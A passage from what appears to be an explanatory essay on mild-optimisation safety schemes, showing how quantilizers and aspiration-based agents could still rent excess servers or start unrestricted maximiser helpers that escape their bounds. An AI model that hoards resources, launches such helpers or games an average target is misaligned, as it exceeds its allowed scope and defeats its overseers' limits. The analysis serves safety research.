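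An aspiration covers a single task, so an agent that rents 20 servers for each of 100 jobs and returns none ends up with 2,000. The apple example avoids this because the household sets each week's target at 26 apples minus those still in stock. A company could likewise subtract the servers already running from each job's target.

### Building an unrestricted helper

Either kind of agent might start a maximiser and leave the work to it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will seldom do so if such delegation is very unlikely under its trusted distribution. If one in 1,000 of the engineers' plans involves an unrestricted optimiser, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 picks such a plan at most 1% of the time. But if engineers hand a fifth of their jobs to AI agents that maximise, the bound exceeds 100% and offers no protection. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one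 when it improves itself, or to make any agent it builds a quantilizer. A maximiser that keeps running in later rounds also breaks the assumption that each round's cost depends only on that round's action.

An aspiration-based agent could meet its target average by usually doing nothing and occasionally starting a helper that takes 2,000 servers. The safety measures might discourage this, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

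The company can exclude every plan that starts an unrestricted helper from a quantilizer's trusted distribution. A plan with zero probability in that distribution has zero probability of being chosen, however small q is and however many choices the agent makes. The company has to recognise those plans first, which is hard when the helper looks like an ordinary program.
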